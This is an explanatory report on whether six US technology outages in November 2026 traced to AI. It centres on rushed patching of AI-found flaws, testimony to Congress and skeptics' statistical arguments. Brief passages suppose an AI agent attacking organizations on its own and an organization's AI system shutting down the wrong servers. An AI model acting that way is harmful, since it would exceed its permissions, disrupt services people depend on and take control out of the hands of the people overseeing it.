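# Were the November 2026 US Technology Outages Caused by AI? The Skeptics' Case

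## The six outages and what "caused by AI" could mean

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, six large organizations in the United States had technology failures: Microsoft; the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control; the bank JPMorgan Chase; United Airlines; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and works on cybersecurity; and Apple. The failures came just after a month in which security researchers, many of them using AI tools, disclosed an unusual number of serious software flaws. The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) called that month "Black October".

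Many people suspected that AI was connected to the outages. Members of Congress reportedly heard that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and other skeptics answered that the causes were ordinary, and Microsoft and the FAA said that AI was not involved. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people meant different things by "caused by AI".

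### What failed, and when

Microsoft's failure affected by far the most people. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reported that 450 million people were without their email. Gioino (2026), in *'The whole internet screams at once'*, reported nearly 3.9 million US complaints about it on Downdetector, a website where users report service failures, against about 90,000 for Chase and 81,000 for Apple. The FAA's failure led to a nationwide ground stop, an order that keeps aircraft from taking off. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that it was the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. United's outage was small compared with these.

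| Date | Organization | What failed | How long | Who felt it | Cause first given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 Nov | Microsoft | Email (Exchange Online, Outlook), Teams and other Microsoft 365 services | Almost 24 hours, per Gioino | 450 million email users; more than 70 countries | A failure during a recent server upgrade |
| 13 Nov | FAA | The network for aircraft communications and radar data | Ground stop of more than four hours | All departing flights; more than 18,000 cancellations in three days, per The Washington Post | Communication issues at several control centers |
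| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and transfers | "Temporary"; no length given | Chase customers and people at other banks sending them money | A software bug in the bank's on-site hardware systems |
| 16 Nov | United Airlines | Pilots' applications | 30 minutes, per Deutscher | Fewer than 150 flights | A technology issue |
| 17 Nov | NSA | NSANet, its internal network for classified communication | No length given | NSA employees | Scheduled routine maintenance |
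| 17 Nov | Apple | App Store, Apple Music, iCloud, Apple Pay, AppleCare | No length given | Apple customers | An internal update |

Sources disagree on several of these entries. Grantham-Philips and colleagues date the Microsoft outage to 11 November, but Microsoft's final report (Microsoft, 2026) dates it to the 12th. Deutscher gives more than 12,000 cancelled flights, while The Washington Post counts more than 18,000 from Friday to Sunday. United's system was down for an hour and a half, three times Deutscher's figure, according to an Associated Press headline collected in *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026). The NSA admitted only to "temporary degradation", but an unnamed defense official said the problem had disrupted the network's operations, according to *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026). *Outage of NSA's classified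 communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the problem appeared fixed by 20 November.

The last column deserves the most caution because it records each organization's early explanation, sometimes given while its engineers were still investigating. The FAA at first cited only communication issues at several control centers, which describes a symptom. By 16 November, Microsoft had changed its explanation from the server upgrade to an older fault, which Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traced to July.

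The count of six comes from a journalist, and other writers drew up different lists. Gioino, who points out that no US agency publishes a running tally of outages, counted four, leaving out United and the NSA. Hochstein, who blogs about software failures, listed nine, adding the hotel company Marriott, the AI developer Anthropic and Workday, whose software handles payroll for other firms. *Outage Chaos* (Grant and Hoffman-Andrews, 2026), written for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, left out United and pointed to trouble at Bank of America and Wells Fargo as well as Chase. The list could be much longer, since Downdetector flagged 67 US services on 17 November alone, compared with 16 on a typical day.

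The share of the outages that trace to AI therefore depends on who drew up the list. One AI-caused outage would be a quarter of a list of four but a ninth of a list of nine. The six also can't be used to estimate how often AI-driven repairs go wrong, because they are the failures that made the news, and an outage makes the news because of how many people it inconveniences or how important its victim is.

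### The vocabulary of a failure

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. A patch is a change to software that repairs a flaw, and a security patch repairs a vulnerability. If a tenant discovered that a strip of plastic could open any of an apartment building's four street doors from outside, the flaw in the locks would be like a vulnerability, and the landlord's new locks would be like a security patch.

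The new bolts are slightly too long. Nobody notices in September, because they still slide into place in mild weather. They are a latent defect, a fault that goes unnoticed until particular conditions expose it. On the first freezing night the metal frames contract and the north door jams. The frost is the trigger, the event that turns the latent defect into a failure. The overlong bolt is the root cause, the underlying fault without which the frost would have done no harm. The tenants now crowd through the other three doors until the handle of one snaps from overuse. Everyone then uses the last two doors, and soon those break as well. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and it happens in computer networks when work moved off broken machines overloads the remaining ones.

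Afterwards, some tenants will blame the frost, others the bolts, and someone will blame the landlord for buying locks in a hurry. They may all be right, since they are describing different points in one chain of events. The same is true of real outages. In its final post-incident report (an organization's own written account of what failed, why, and what it will change), Microsoft named a latent defect in Windows, three operating conditions that together triggered it, and an automatic shift of traffic once servers stopped responding. A journalist with room to name only one cause could fairly choose any of these.

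### Five claims that ran together

The most alarming claim was that an AI system had attacked the organizations, either on behalf of criminals or a hostile state, or on its own. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, wrote that people online immediately pointed to an "AI agent doomsday" (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision). The fear had some basis. The Washington Post noted that the FBI had recently warned of attackers using an open-source AI platform called ARTEX to automate phases of their cyberattacks.

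"Caused by AI" could also describe an outage with no attacker, in which an AI system that an organization was using on its own network made a mistake, such as shutting down the wrong servers.

"Caused by AI" could also mean that the outage came from a bug in AI-written code. The AI system may have written the code months before the outage, after which a programmer accepted it and reviewers missed the bug. Walker reports that AI has sped up writing software so much that checking new code has become a bottleneck, and that overwhelmed reviewers may let mistakes through.

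Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, made a remark that fits several of these ideas. On Fox News on 16 November he said that cybersecurity officials had told him the events were unrelated, but he then quoted an unnamed technical adviser as saying "I believe it's the SI". "SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Walker took Mullin to be suggesting that AI systems able to write and change code had contributed. That could mean that an agent altered a live system, or that code written long before contained a bug. A nervous viewer could just as easily have thought Mullin meant an attack.

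The less dramatic claim, and the one that matters most for the dispute, is that an AI tool finds a vulnerability, people hurry to repair it, and the hurried repair breaks something. This report calls this the AI-patching explanation. The AI tool's role can end with the discovery, and people may write, approve and install the patch. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in a statement quoted by Tucker and Toropin that AI finds vulnerabilities so fast that companies and agencies feel pressure to patch them "immediately, often all at once", on systems not built for that pace. He said that the evidence so far pointed to this explanation, but that the incidents still needed explaining.

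The broadest claim is that AI has raised the general pace of change, so organizations write more software, replace more old equipment and test less, and more things break. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told Walker that organizations were cutting out cross-checks and stress tests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, mixed this claim with the AI-patching explanation when he spoke on CNBC of people who "patch and upgrade" outdated systems, though an upgrade may have nothing to do with a vulnerability. The claim about pace implies more outages across thousands of organizations, so one organization's post-incident report can neither confirm nor refute it.

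Separating these claims shows how little some denials rule out. Suppose a company announces that "no AI was involved" in its outage. A reasonable listener takes this to mean that no AI system attacked the company, ran the equipment that failed, or wrote the code at fault. But the statement covers only the outage itself, not the reason for any patch that led to it. The company could honestly say it even if an engineer caused the outage by installing a human-written patch for a vulnerability that an AI tool had found.

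Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents", Grantham-Philips and colleagues report, but it did not specify the purpose of the network fix that contained the latent defect. That omission is not evidence against Microsoft, since a company with an ordinary fault would have said much the same.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that there was "zero evidence" of hackers or hostile states and that the outages had different causes. This counts against an attack, but Rubio and Warner could both be right, because six failures with different mechanisms can still share a background pressure, just as six road accidents on an icy morning can involve different drivers and different mistakes.

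An explanation that is compatible with nearly every denial is also easy to keep believing without evidence, and "they were all patching something" is true of almost any large organization in almost any week. The AI-patching explanation is useful only if it is split into claims that someone could check.

### The four links

For an outage to trace to AI-driven patching, four things must hold:

1. A change to software, settings or equipment helped cause the outage.
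2. That change was a security patch.
3. AI helped find the vulnerability that the patch repaired.
4. The organization rushed the patch, or bunched it together with others, because of such AI finds.

The change in the first link may have triggered the outage, or it may have introduced a latent defect that something else triggered later. Most of the causes first given in November support only this link, if any. "Maintenance", "update" and "upgrade" can refer to security patches or to many other kinds of work, so they neither establish the second link nor rule it out.

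The third link depends on the history of a particular vulnerability, and comparing dates can settle part of it. The best-known candidate is PHP2Shell, a pair of vulnerabilities in the web programming language PHP that researchers found with AI help and disclosed on 21 October 2026, three weeks before the first of the six outages. A second AI-assisted discovery, in the programming language Java, became public only on 17 November, and the patch that followed came too late to explain the outages at Microsoft, the FAA, Chase or United.

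The fourth link matters most for establishing causation, and public discussion skipped it most often. Rushing means cutting short the testing that would have caught the fault. Prince Kohli, a software-testing executive whom Deutscher quotes, described companies deploying fixes without fully understanding their effect on connected systems. Bunching means installing so many patches together that they interfere with one another, or that too many machines restart at the same time. In either case, the organization must have been hurrying when it made the change. If a patch installed in July introduced a latent defect that caused a failure in November, the relevant evidence is how the organization worked in July.

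The explanation requires all four links to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each link is 80 percent likely given that the earlier ones hold, the probability of the whole explanation is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent.

An invented example shows how an outage can come close to counting as "caused by AI" and still fall short. One Saturday, the card readers in a supermarket chain stop working for three hours. The night before, the chain had installed a new version of its payment software, which does not work with an older model of reader that a third of the stores still use. So a change helped cause the outage. That change was a security patch, since it closed a hole through which thieves could have copied card numbers. The software's maker credits an AI tool with finding the hole. These three links hold, and the headline "AI-found flaw led to checkout chaos" would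 be accurate.

But the maker had issued the patch in its ordinary quarterly release. The chain tested it for the usual six weeks and installed it on a date fixed in the spring. The tests missed the problem because the test laboratory had none of the old readers. If a human researcher had found the hole, the chain would have followed the same calendar and the readers would have failed on the same Saturday. The fourth link therefore fails, and the outage is an ordinary testing mistake, even though an AI tool found the hole. The link would hold if the chain had cut its testing from six weeks to two days because AI tools had found five other urgent holes that month, provided that the longer test would have caught the fault.

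In the supermarket case every fact is known. For the November outages, outsiders often had only a sentence or two from the organization concerned, so many links had to be marked "unknown". One failed link rules an outage out regardless of the other three, but an outage with three established links and one unknown stays open until somebody produces the missing record.

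## What Congress was told about AI-driven patching

The AI-patching explanation spread mainly through one newspaper article. On 17 November, Jeff Stein of The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that AI-driven patches were behind the outages. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026), a forum post that takes its title from Stein's headline, reproduces the article's central paragraphs.

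### The Washington Sun story

Stein relied on three unnamed sources "familiar with the private conversations". They told him that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed the week's outages on attempts to fix vulnerabilities that AI had identified. An unnamed congressional official said that AI models were finding "massive vulnerabilities", which made patching more urgent, and that organizations were pushing through many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for". Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, adds from the story that banks and agencies were using the AI models on their own systems and felt pressure to close the gaps fast because they knew attackers had similar tools.

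In this account the repairs did the damage, so Stein's story lends no support to the idea that an AI system broke anything itself.

Banks' searches of their own systems make the claim harder to check. Outsiders can compare dates for public vulnerabilities such as PHP2Shell, but a flaw that a bank's AI tool found in the bank's own software may never become public. In that case, only the bank can say when it learned of the flaw and how quickly it acted.

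Stein did not say which outages the executives and the NSA were explaining or which patches had gone wrong, and he cited no document. "Wall Street executives" could mean people from several firms. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists five banks whose customers reported trouble on 16 November: Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and Truist. An executive from any of them could have briefed Congress without knowing what had failed at JPMorgan Chase.

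Even if the report of the briefings is accurate, it is evidence about at most two of the six outages, those at Chase and the NSA. A bank can find out why its own payments failed, and the NSA can find out why NSANet did, but neither has the same access to Apple's servers or United's pilot applications. The evidence is weaker for Chase because nobody has said publicly that JPMorgan was among the banks that spoke.

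The claim had also passed through several people before it reached readers. A bank's engineers would normally explain a failure to its executives, who in this case spoke to members of Congress, and somebody who knew of those conversations then spoke to Stein. Qualifications get lost in such retelling, and an executive who said "we have had to patch much faster this autumn, and that may be part of it" could easily be reported as blaming AI-driven patches.

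### One report, many headlines

By the following day the story seemed to have spread widely. Stanciuc retold it for The Next Web and said that the outlet had not independently verified it. Ibbetson (2026), in the Daily Mail's *Inside the secret briefings*, relied on the same three sources and the same congressional official. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, presented an anonymous account of private conversations as a public admission. Tangermann also described the updates as a defense against future AI attacks, which changes the claim, because a patch for a flaw found by AI also keeps out human attackers.

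The most circular case involves Nicole Perlroth, a former cybersecurity reporter for The New York Times. On 17 November, Perlroth posted a long thread arguing that AI was forcing organizations to update software too quickly. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) reports that Perlroth was careful at first, writing "I don't want to get out over my skis here". That night Perlroth pointed to Stein's story and wrote that this "was, actually, the case". McAfee then wrote that new reporting suggested Perlroth had been mostly right. A reader who saw the thread, the follow-up and McAfee's article might count three confirmations, but the only new evidence was Stein's three sources.

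Neither the Financial Times nor Politico appears to have independently confirmed the briefings. The closest outside support is BNN Bloomberg's *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters story in which experts said the disruptions were likely tied to companies' efforts to patch vulnerabilities. Their opinion makes Stein's story more plausible but doesn't corroborate it, because they could have reached it without knowing what a banker told a senator.

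One outlet, Crosscheck, tried to check the story. *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated two claims "unproven" and one "misleading", on the grounds that explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted the unnamed sources. "Unproven" seems right, but the bank's and the NSA's explanations do not necessarily contradict the sources, since a software bug or "scheduled routine maintenance" may involve a security patch. The conflict is over the words "scheduled" and "routine", because Stein's sources described a rush. The FAA's explanation, which involved newly installed routers, is harder to reconcile with AI-driven patching, but Stein did not report that the FAA had briefed anyone.

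### What lawmakers said on the record

Senator Warner's statement about the pressure to patch is the clearest public version of the explanation. He made it on the day Stein's story appeared. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, quotes Warner introducing it as what "appears to be happening", and IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) reports it in similarly tentative terms. Warner gave no evidence about any particular outage.

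Warner's statement may not be independent of Stein's story either. If bankers and NSA officials did brief members of Congress that week, they might well have briefed Warner, as the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. His statement and the newspaper story could then describe the same conversations.

Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was more guarded. On 18 November he said it was "possible" that faster discovery and patching of vulnerabilities "could cause more frequent outages", and added that the "breakneck pace of patching" was vital for security. Starks counts Himes among those who held AI-driven discoveries at least partly to blame, but the words Starks quotes are weaker, because they concern what might happen in general and do not mention AI.

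Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, was the bluntest, saying that the outages "are not coincidences, and they are connected to cybersecurity", that attacks were "exploding" and that everyone was "frantically patching systems". The AI-patching explanation requires a rush like the one he described, but he blamed the rush on attackers. He also criticized cuts to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps industry protect its systems.

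### The hearing of 18 November

Walkinshaw was speaking at the House Homeland Security Committee's annual hearing on worldwide threats, held the day after the NSA and Apple outages. The witnesses were Clayton, Mullin and Christopher Raia, the deputy director of the FBI. All three insisted that the outages were unrelated to each other and did not come from a cyberattack, according to *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL.

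In his opening remarks at the House hearing, Clayton called the failures "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). He later told the committee that "the rate of patching, the rate of upgrading of systems, is increasing" and attributed this to "advancements in compute and in applications". He also said that hostile actors were using the same advances to scan for vulnerabilities, and that sophisticated financial institutions were using them to fight back.

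Reporters described the testimony differently. Starks wrote that the witnesses repeatedly cited patching but did not specify that AI had unearthed the vulnerabilities. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, wrote that the witnesses blamed emerging AI capabilities, old infrastructure, and more patching and upgrading. Both descriptions are defensible. "Advancements in compute and in applications" is a natural way to describe AI without using the word, and a listener who already suspected AI would have taken it to mean that. Clayton had come closer to a specific claim the day before, when he tied the NSA failure to maintenance involving PHP.

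Mullin said he was 98 percent confident that the outages had "nothing to do with our adversaries hacking". This widely quoted figure concerns only hacking, not whether patches were to blame. Matishak noted the change from two days earlier, when Mullin had suggested on television that AI might be responsible. Between those two statements, Mullin said on CNBC that organizations were "pushing new technology on top of really old computer systems", which could describe a security patch or a new router.

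Raia, speaking for the investigators, said FBI cyber teams had been involved "from day one" and had found no sign of malicious activity. He said the bureau would keep working until it was "120 percent sure".

| Speaker | Named AI-found flaws? | Named patching? | Were the outages connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | Yes | Yes | Suggested a shared pressure |
| Himes | Not in the words quoted | Yes, as a possible cause of more outages | Did not say |
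| Walkinshaw | No; he named cyberattacks | Yes | "Not coincidences" |
| Clayton | Not explicitly | Yes | Called them "separate" and "unrelated" |
| Mullin | Not at the hearing | Yes, with maintenance | No |
| Raia | No | No remark quoted | No |

Only Warner's statement contains the whole AI-patching explanation. Clayton, who was in the best position to know about several of the outages, supported its first half, that organizations were changing their systems faster. But he rejected the idea that this made the outages one event. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, summarized the testimony as tying the disruptions to "routine maintenance and patching". If the patching was routine, nobody was rushing, and the fourth link fails.

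### How finding more flaws could cause more outages

AI tools can read enormous amounts of code, including old code that human researchers had little reason to revisit, and they find vulnerabilities that people had missed for years. Software makers then have to write more patches. Stanciuc, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed a record of about 1,400 security flaws, roughly eight times the figure of about 170 a year earlier. Perlroth gave a lower figure for the industry, saying that AI had tripled the pace of vulnerability discovery from the previous year.

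One of these numbers covers a single company in a record month, while the other covers discoveries generally. Neither separates the flaws that AI found from the rest. An eightfold rise in one year would be hard to explain without AI, but a total can't show whether the third link holds for any one outage.

The time available for repairs is also shrinking. Perlroth wrote that the "mean time to exploit" had fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attackers first used a flaw, on average, a week before the flaw or its patch became public. A few very early attacks can pull this average below zero. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch appears and a tenth flaw 97 days before, the average is minus seven days, though a company that patched within two days would have been safe in nine cases out of ten. Even so, a patch that waits three weeks for testing leaves systems exposed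 for those three weeks.

So organizations test less. A company whose staff can properly test 20 fixes a day would need under nine working days for a batch of 170, but 70 working days for a batch of 1,400, by which time several more monthly batches would have arrived. Real companies don't test this way, because Microsoft bundles its fixes and few companies use every product they cover, but they face a similar choice. They can hire more testers, leave known vulnerabilities open for longer, or install less-tested software. Perlroth described the third option when she wrote of pressure "to compress patching windows".

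The age of the equipment matters in the last step, the failure itself. Many patches take effect only when a machine restarts. A server that has run for years without a restart may depend on a setting that somebody typed in by hand and never saved, and the restart erases that setting. While one machine restarts, others have to take over its work, and in an old system nobody may ever have tested that handover at full load. If the organization restarts many machines in one night, the few still running may not handle the load. This could be what Stein's official meant by more patches than the system was designed for. Clayton told the committee that having old and new equipment on the same network made upgrades "challenging". Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with ageing systems not designed for modern threats.

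Some of the steps are better supported than others. The growth in patches is well documented for Microsoft, and it almost automatically creates pressure to install them quickly. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that IT teams were scrambling to fix AI-found flaws and that some of the patches were causing failures. But the claim that somebody cut testing short before the six outages rests on unnamed sources and inference. The Cato Institute and other skeptics have argued that ordinary faults explain the outages without any shortened testing.

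The mechanism could also be real and still explain few outages. Suppose a country normally has 20 serious outages a month, and a security patch causes one of them. If patching increases eightfold and each patch is as risky as before, patches would cause eight outages a month and everything else would still cause 19. That would be an alarming change, but about 70 percent of the 27 outages would have nothing to do with security patches. If rushed patches are also riskier, patches would cause a larger share, but nobody has published the failure rates needed to calculate how much larger.

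### Who benefits from this explanation

A bank explaining a failure to Congress would rather say that it had to fix dangerous security holes quickly than that it carelessly released faulty software. Banks were also frustrated at paying AI companies for protection against AI-powered threats, as PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) describes. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, compared this to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". An outage they could trace to AI would strengthen that complaint.

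But the banks had been under pressure for months. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting in April to make sure banks were taking precautions against the risks from Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and similar models. The meeting gave the banks a convenient excuse in November, since they could say they had done what the government asked. It also makes it more likely that they really were patching in a hurry. And admitting to a rush is risky, because a regulator may ask why the bank skipped its tests.

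The agencies had reasons to prefer the word "maintenance" to a more dramatic one. A failed update is embarrassing for the NSA, but a breach of its classified network would be a disaster. The administration wanted to calm the public after its officials had given several explanations of the ground stop. Calling the outages separate also helped it avoid questions about whether the government had a wider problem, when CISA had lost staff and still had no Senate-confirmed leader.

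A wider problem was useful to Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reported on 4 November, before any of the outages, that they were planning aggressive oversight of CISA's budget cuts and of AI guardrails. Walkinshaw's remarks fit the first aim and Warner's fit the second. The plans came before the outages, which is a reason to read both men's statements with some care but doesn't make them wrong. Warner could have scored an easier point by encouraging fears of an AI attack, but he discouraged them.

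### After the hearing

*Warner on recent tech outages* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Warner held to his position on 19 November, saying there was no evidence of an "AI-generated attack", and called for federal regulation. *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI…* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Warner, who is to chair the Senate Intelligence Committee in the new Congress, wants a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities. Such a law might help with the third link if companies had to say how they found a flaw, but it would not reveal how long they had tested the patch.

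Mullin's plan was more modest. He said at the hearing that the administration would hold a call with companies about warning customers before an upgrade, and stressed that "we're not pressuring the industry to do it". Such warnings would at least let outsiders see whether a failure coincided with a planned change.

On 24 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* that former security officials had warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Around the start of December, two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee heard testimony on the subject from Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit research group. In his testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) used three cyber incidents and one recent technology outage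 to illustrate the challenges facing cybersecurity, and asked Congress to lead the response.

None of this produced a new witness to the private briefings. Apparently, by early December, the Sun had not corrected its story and no bank executive or NSA official had repeated its central claim on the record.

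## The argument that the causes were ordinary

The Cato Institute argued that the causes were ordinary, and various engineers, journalists and security specialists reached similar conclusions on different grounds. Skeptics could accept that the private briefings happened, because bankers and NSA officials could have told Congress exactly what Stein's sources described and still have been wrong, or have been right about only one of the outages.

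Calling the causes "ordinary" rules out an attack by an AI system, and it fits badly with an organization's own AI system shutting down the wrong servers. But the word is too loose to settle most of the other claims about AI. A bug is an ordinary cause whether a programmer or an AI system wrote the code, and a bad patch is an ordinary cause whatever made the organization install it that week. Cato's conclusion alone therefore leaves open whether an outage could have begun with a hurried repair of a flaw that AI had found. The more specific arguments that follow come from other skeptics, not Cato.

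### The argument in four premises

No single skeptic made the whole case, but several of them together argued roughly as follows:

1. Large computer systems fail often, mostly through software bugs, equipment faults, overload and botched changes.
2. Each organization gave a cause of this kind for its own outage.
3. The causes differed from one outage to the next.
4. Unrelated failures sometimes fall close together by chance, and people who notice them assume a connection.

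If all four hold, nobody needs a common cause, AI included, to explain the week.

The premise about how often systems fail has the most support. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026), a trade magazine's ranking, covers roughly the first half of the year and describes many mundane failures. On 14 January the wireless carrier Verizon lost voice and data service, and Downdetector logged more than 2.3 million reports, over ten times the November complaints about Chase and Apple combined. Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot failed the next day after a configuration change, and Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services failed on 21 January and again the next day. In February Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, changed how it managed some customers' internet addresses and accidentally withdrew about 1,100 blocks of them, causing an outage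 that lasted more than six hours. In May a cooling failure overheated an Amazon data center in Virginia. In June a poorly designed database index overloaded part of the system behind Google's Gemini, and Google took almost 15 hours to restore full service.

Several of these failures followed a change someone had made, but CRN doesn't describe any of the changes as a security patch. Organizations can evidently break their own systems without a flood of AI-found vulnerabilities to fix. The magazine also reports that Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, attributes 43 percent of downtime events to network and IT problems, about 30 percent to cybersecurity and 24 percent to application or infrastructure failures. The cybersecurity share is significant, but the figures don't separate failed security patches from attacks.

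Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were cascading failures, "a decades-old phenomenon", and had nothing to do with writing or shipping code with AI. Fong-Jones compared them to the gridlock that spreads from a broken traffic light at a busy intersection.

The comparison explains well how a small fault becomes a large outage, but not what caused the small fault. A security patch that takes too many servers out of service at once could start a cascade just as a blown bulb could. Fong-Jones's denial also leaves open the role of flaws that AI found, because it concerns only code that AI wrote or helped to release.

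The weight of the organizations' explanations depends on how far one trusts the organizations. Liz Wolfe, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason on 18 November, judged that most of the trouble "appears to be self-inflicted: upgrades, maintenance, and software bugs". But Wolfe also reported that people inside the FAA and the NSA doubted the official explanations. Air traffic controllers had pointed out that routine maintenance normally happens at night, not in the middle of a busy Friday. Their point bears on whether the work was routine or rushed, but it is not evidence of AI.

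The stated causes did differ, which rules out a single fault that hit every organization at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and airlines, banks and hospitals all failed in the same way at the same moment. Nothing like that happened in November 2026. "There's very little that these incidents have in common", Fong-Jones said, and the explanations Walker collected support this: delayed transactions at Chase, a flood of network traffic on old equipment at the FAA, and a months-old bug at Microsoft. These differences are much weaker evidence against a shared pressure to hurry.

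### What the skeptics disagree about

Some of the best-known skeptical arguments opposed claims that the outages were an attack. In *The other side of scale*, Grossman (2026) called it a fallacy to assume that simultaneous events must be connected. Grossman was answering pundits who saw a plan to do harm, including people who thought somebody was probing the American system for weaknesses. Grossman also gave a counterexample, in which a person incubating measles spends time with a group of unvaccinated people and the resulting illnesses do have a common cause. That inference is safe because doctors know how measles spreads and can trace who met whom, whereas a run of outages within six days comes with no such tracing.

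Greenwood (2026), in *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, covered only one of the six outages and judged it unlikely, on the evidence so far, that AI had "directly" caused it. This is a reasonable answer to people who thought an AI system had grounded the planes, but it leaves open the AI-patching explanation, in which AI was an indirect cause.

Others said only that the case was unproven. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 saw nothing public that tied the outages to rushed security updates. Hochstein reviewed the reporting on each of nine outages and found explicit mention of vulnerability patching only in the NSA's. This lack of public evidence means a good deal for Microsoft, which described its failure in detail, but very little for a bank that has released two sentences. Grant and Hoffman-Andrews, like the other skeptics, wrote that technical outages "are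 nothing new", then asked whether hackers, AI or international conflict could explain why so many large ones seemed to come so close together.

Walker wrote in Axios that the outages were probably unconnected, but also that in most cases they "have been attributed to software patching". Walker most likely used "patching" to mean any software change, since none of the causes the article lists, such as an internal bug at Chase and a "technology problem" at United, is on its face a security patch. Readers who take the word strictly would see a flat contradiction of Hochstein and conclude that the second link holds for most of the six outages, when the reporting established it for one at most.

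The most thorough attempt to blame something other than AI was *Why is Everything Breaking?*, which Hanna and Muldowney published on 1 December in a newsletter critical of AI hype. They blamed technical debt, the shortcuts that programmers take to finish sooner, such as skipping documentation or writing code that works for now but is hard to change later. These shortcuts save effort at first but create more work later. Managers rarely want to pay people to clean up technical debt, because the work produces nothing a customer can see. Meanwhile, the engineers who understood the old code leave or lose their jobs, and those who remain have to maintain systems that nobody fully understands.

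Hanna and Muldowney argued against the theory that AI-written code had broken in use, but they did not rule it out. They wrote that it "very well may be the case" but that the public would probably never learn of it, because a company that had laid off programmers in favor of AI would be unlikely to publicize the result. They also thought the push to adopt AI makes technical debt worse by rewarding companies for producing more code with fewer people. Although they count as skeptics, they accept a version of the broadest claim, that AI has raised the pace of change beyond what organizations can handle. They do not discuss AI-found vulnerabilities.

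John Herrman, a technology columnist at New York magazine, is even harder to classify. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, quotes his view that the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence", though such outages were likely to become routine. Raw Story's *'The machines are sick'* (2026) reports that his column also warned of a repeat of the "Summer of the Shark" in 2001, when heavy news coverage convinced many Americans that shark attacks were surging, although experts said they were not. But Herrman also reported an emerging view among security specialists that any real increase in failures might come from the rush to patch and upgrade old software. These views are consistent, since six outages in six days may be mostly luck even if the underlying rate is slowly rising.

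### How often chance would produce six outages in six days

The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Walker that "humans see patterns in everything". That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that this pattern was an illusion. To show that, one would need to know how likely six outages in six days would be if they were unrelated.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 outages comparable to these six happen each year, independently of one another. A six-day window then contains an average of 60 × 6/365, or 0.99 outages. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the chance of exactly *k* outages when the average is *m* is e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. The chance of six or more is 1 minus the chances of zero, one, two, three, four and five. With *m* at 0.99, that chance is about 0.055 percent, or one in 1,800.

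The 0.00055 chance of six or more outages applies to a six-day window chosen in advance, and nobody chose 12 to 17 November in advance. A cluster in March would have alarmed people just as much, and a year contains 61 separate six-day windows. The chance that at least one of them has six or more outages is 1 − (1 − 0.00055)^61, or about 3 percent. That is still unlikely, but coincidences this unlikely happen to somebody every year.

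The result depends enormously on the assumed number of outages:

| Comparable outages a year (illustrative) | Average in six days | Chance of six or more in one given window | Chance of at least one such window in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.055% | 3% |
| 120 | 2.0 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 240 | 3.9 | 21% | Almost 100% |

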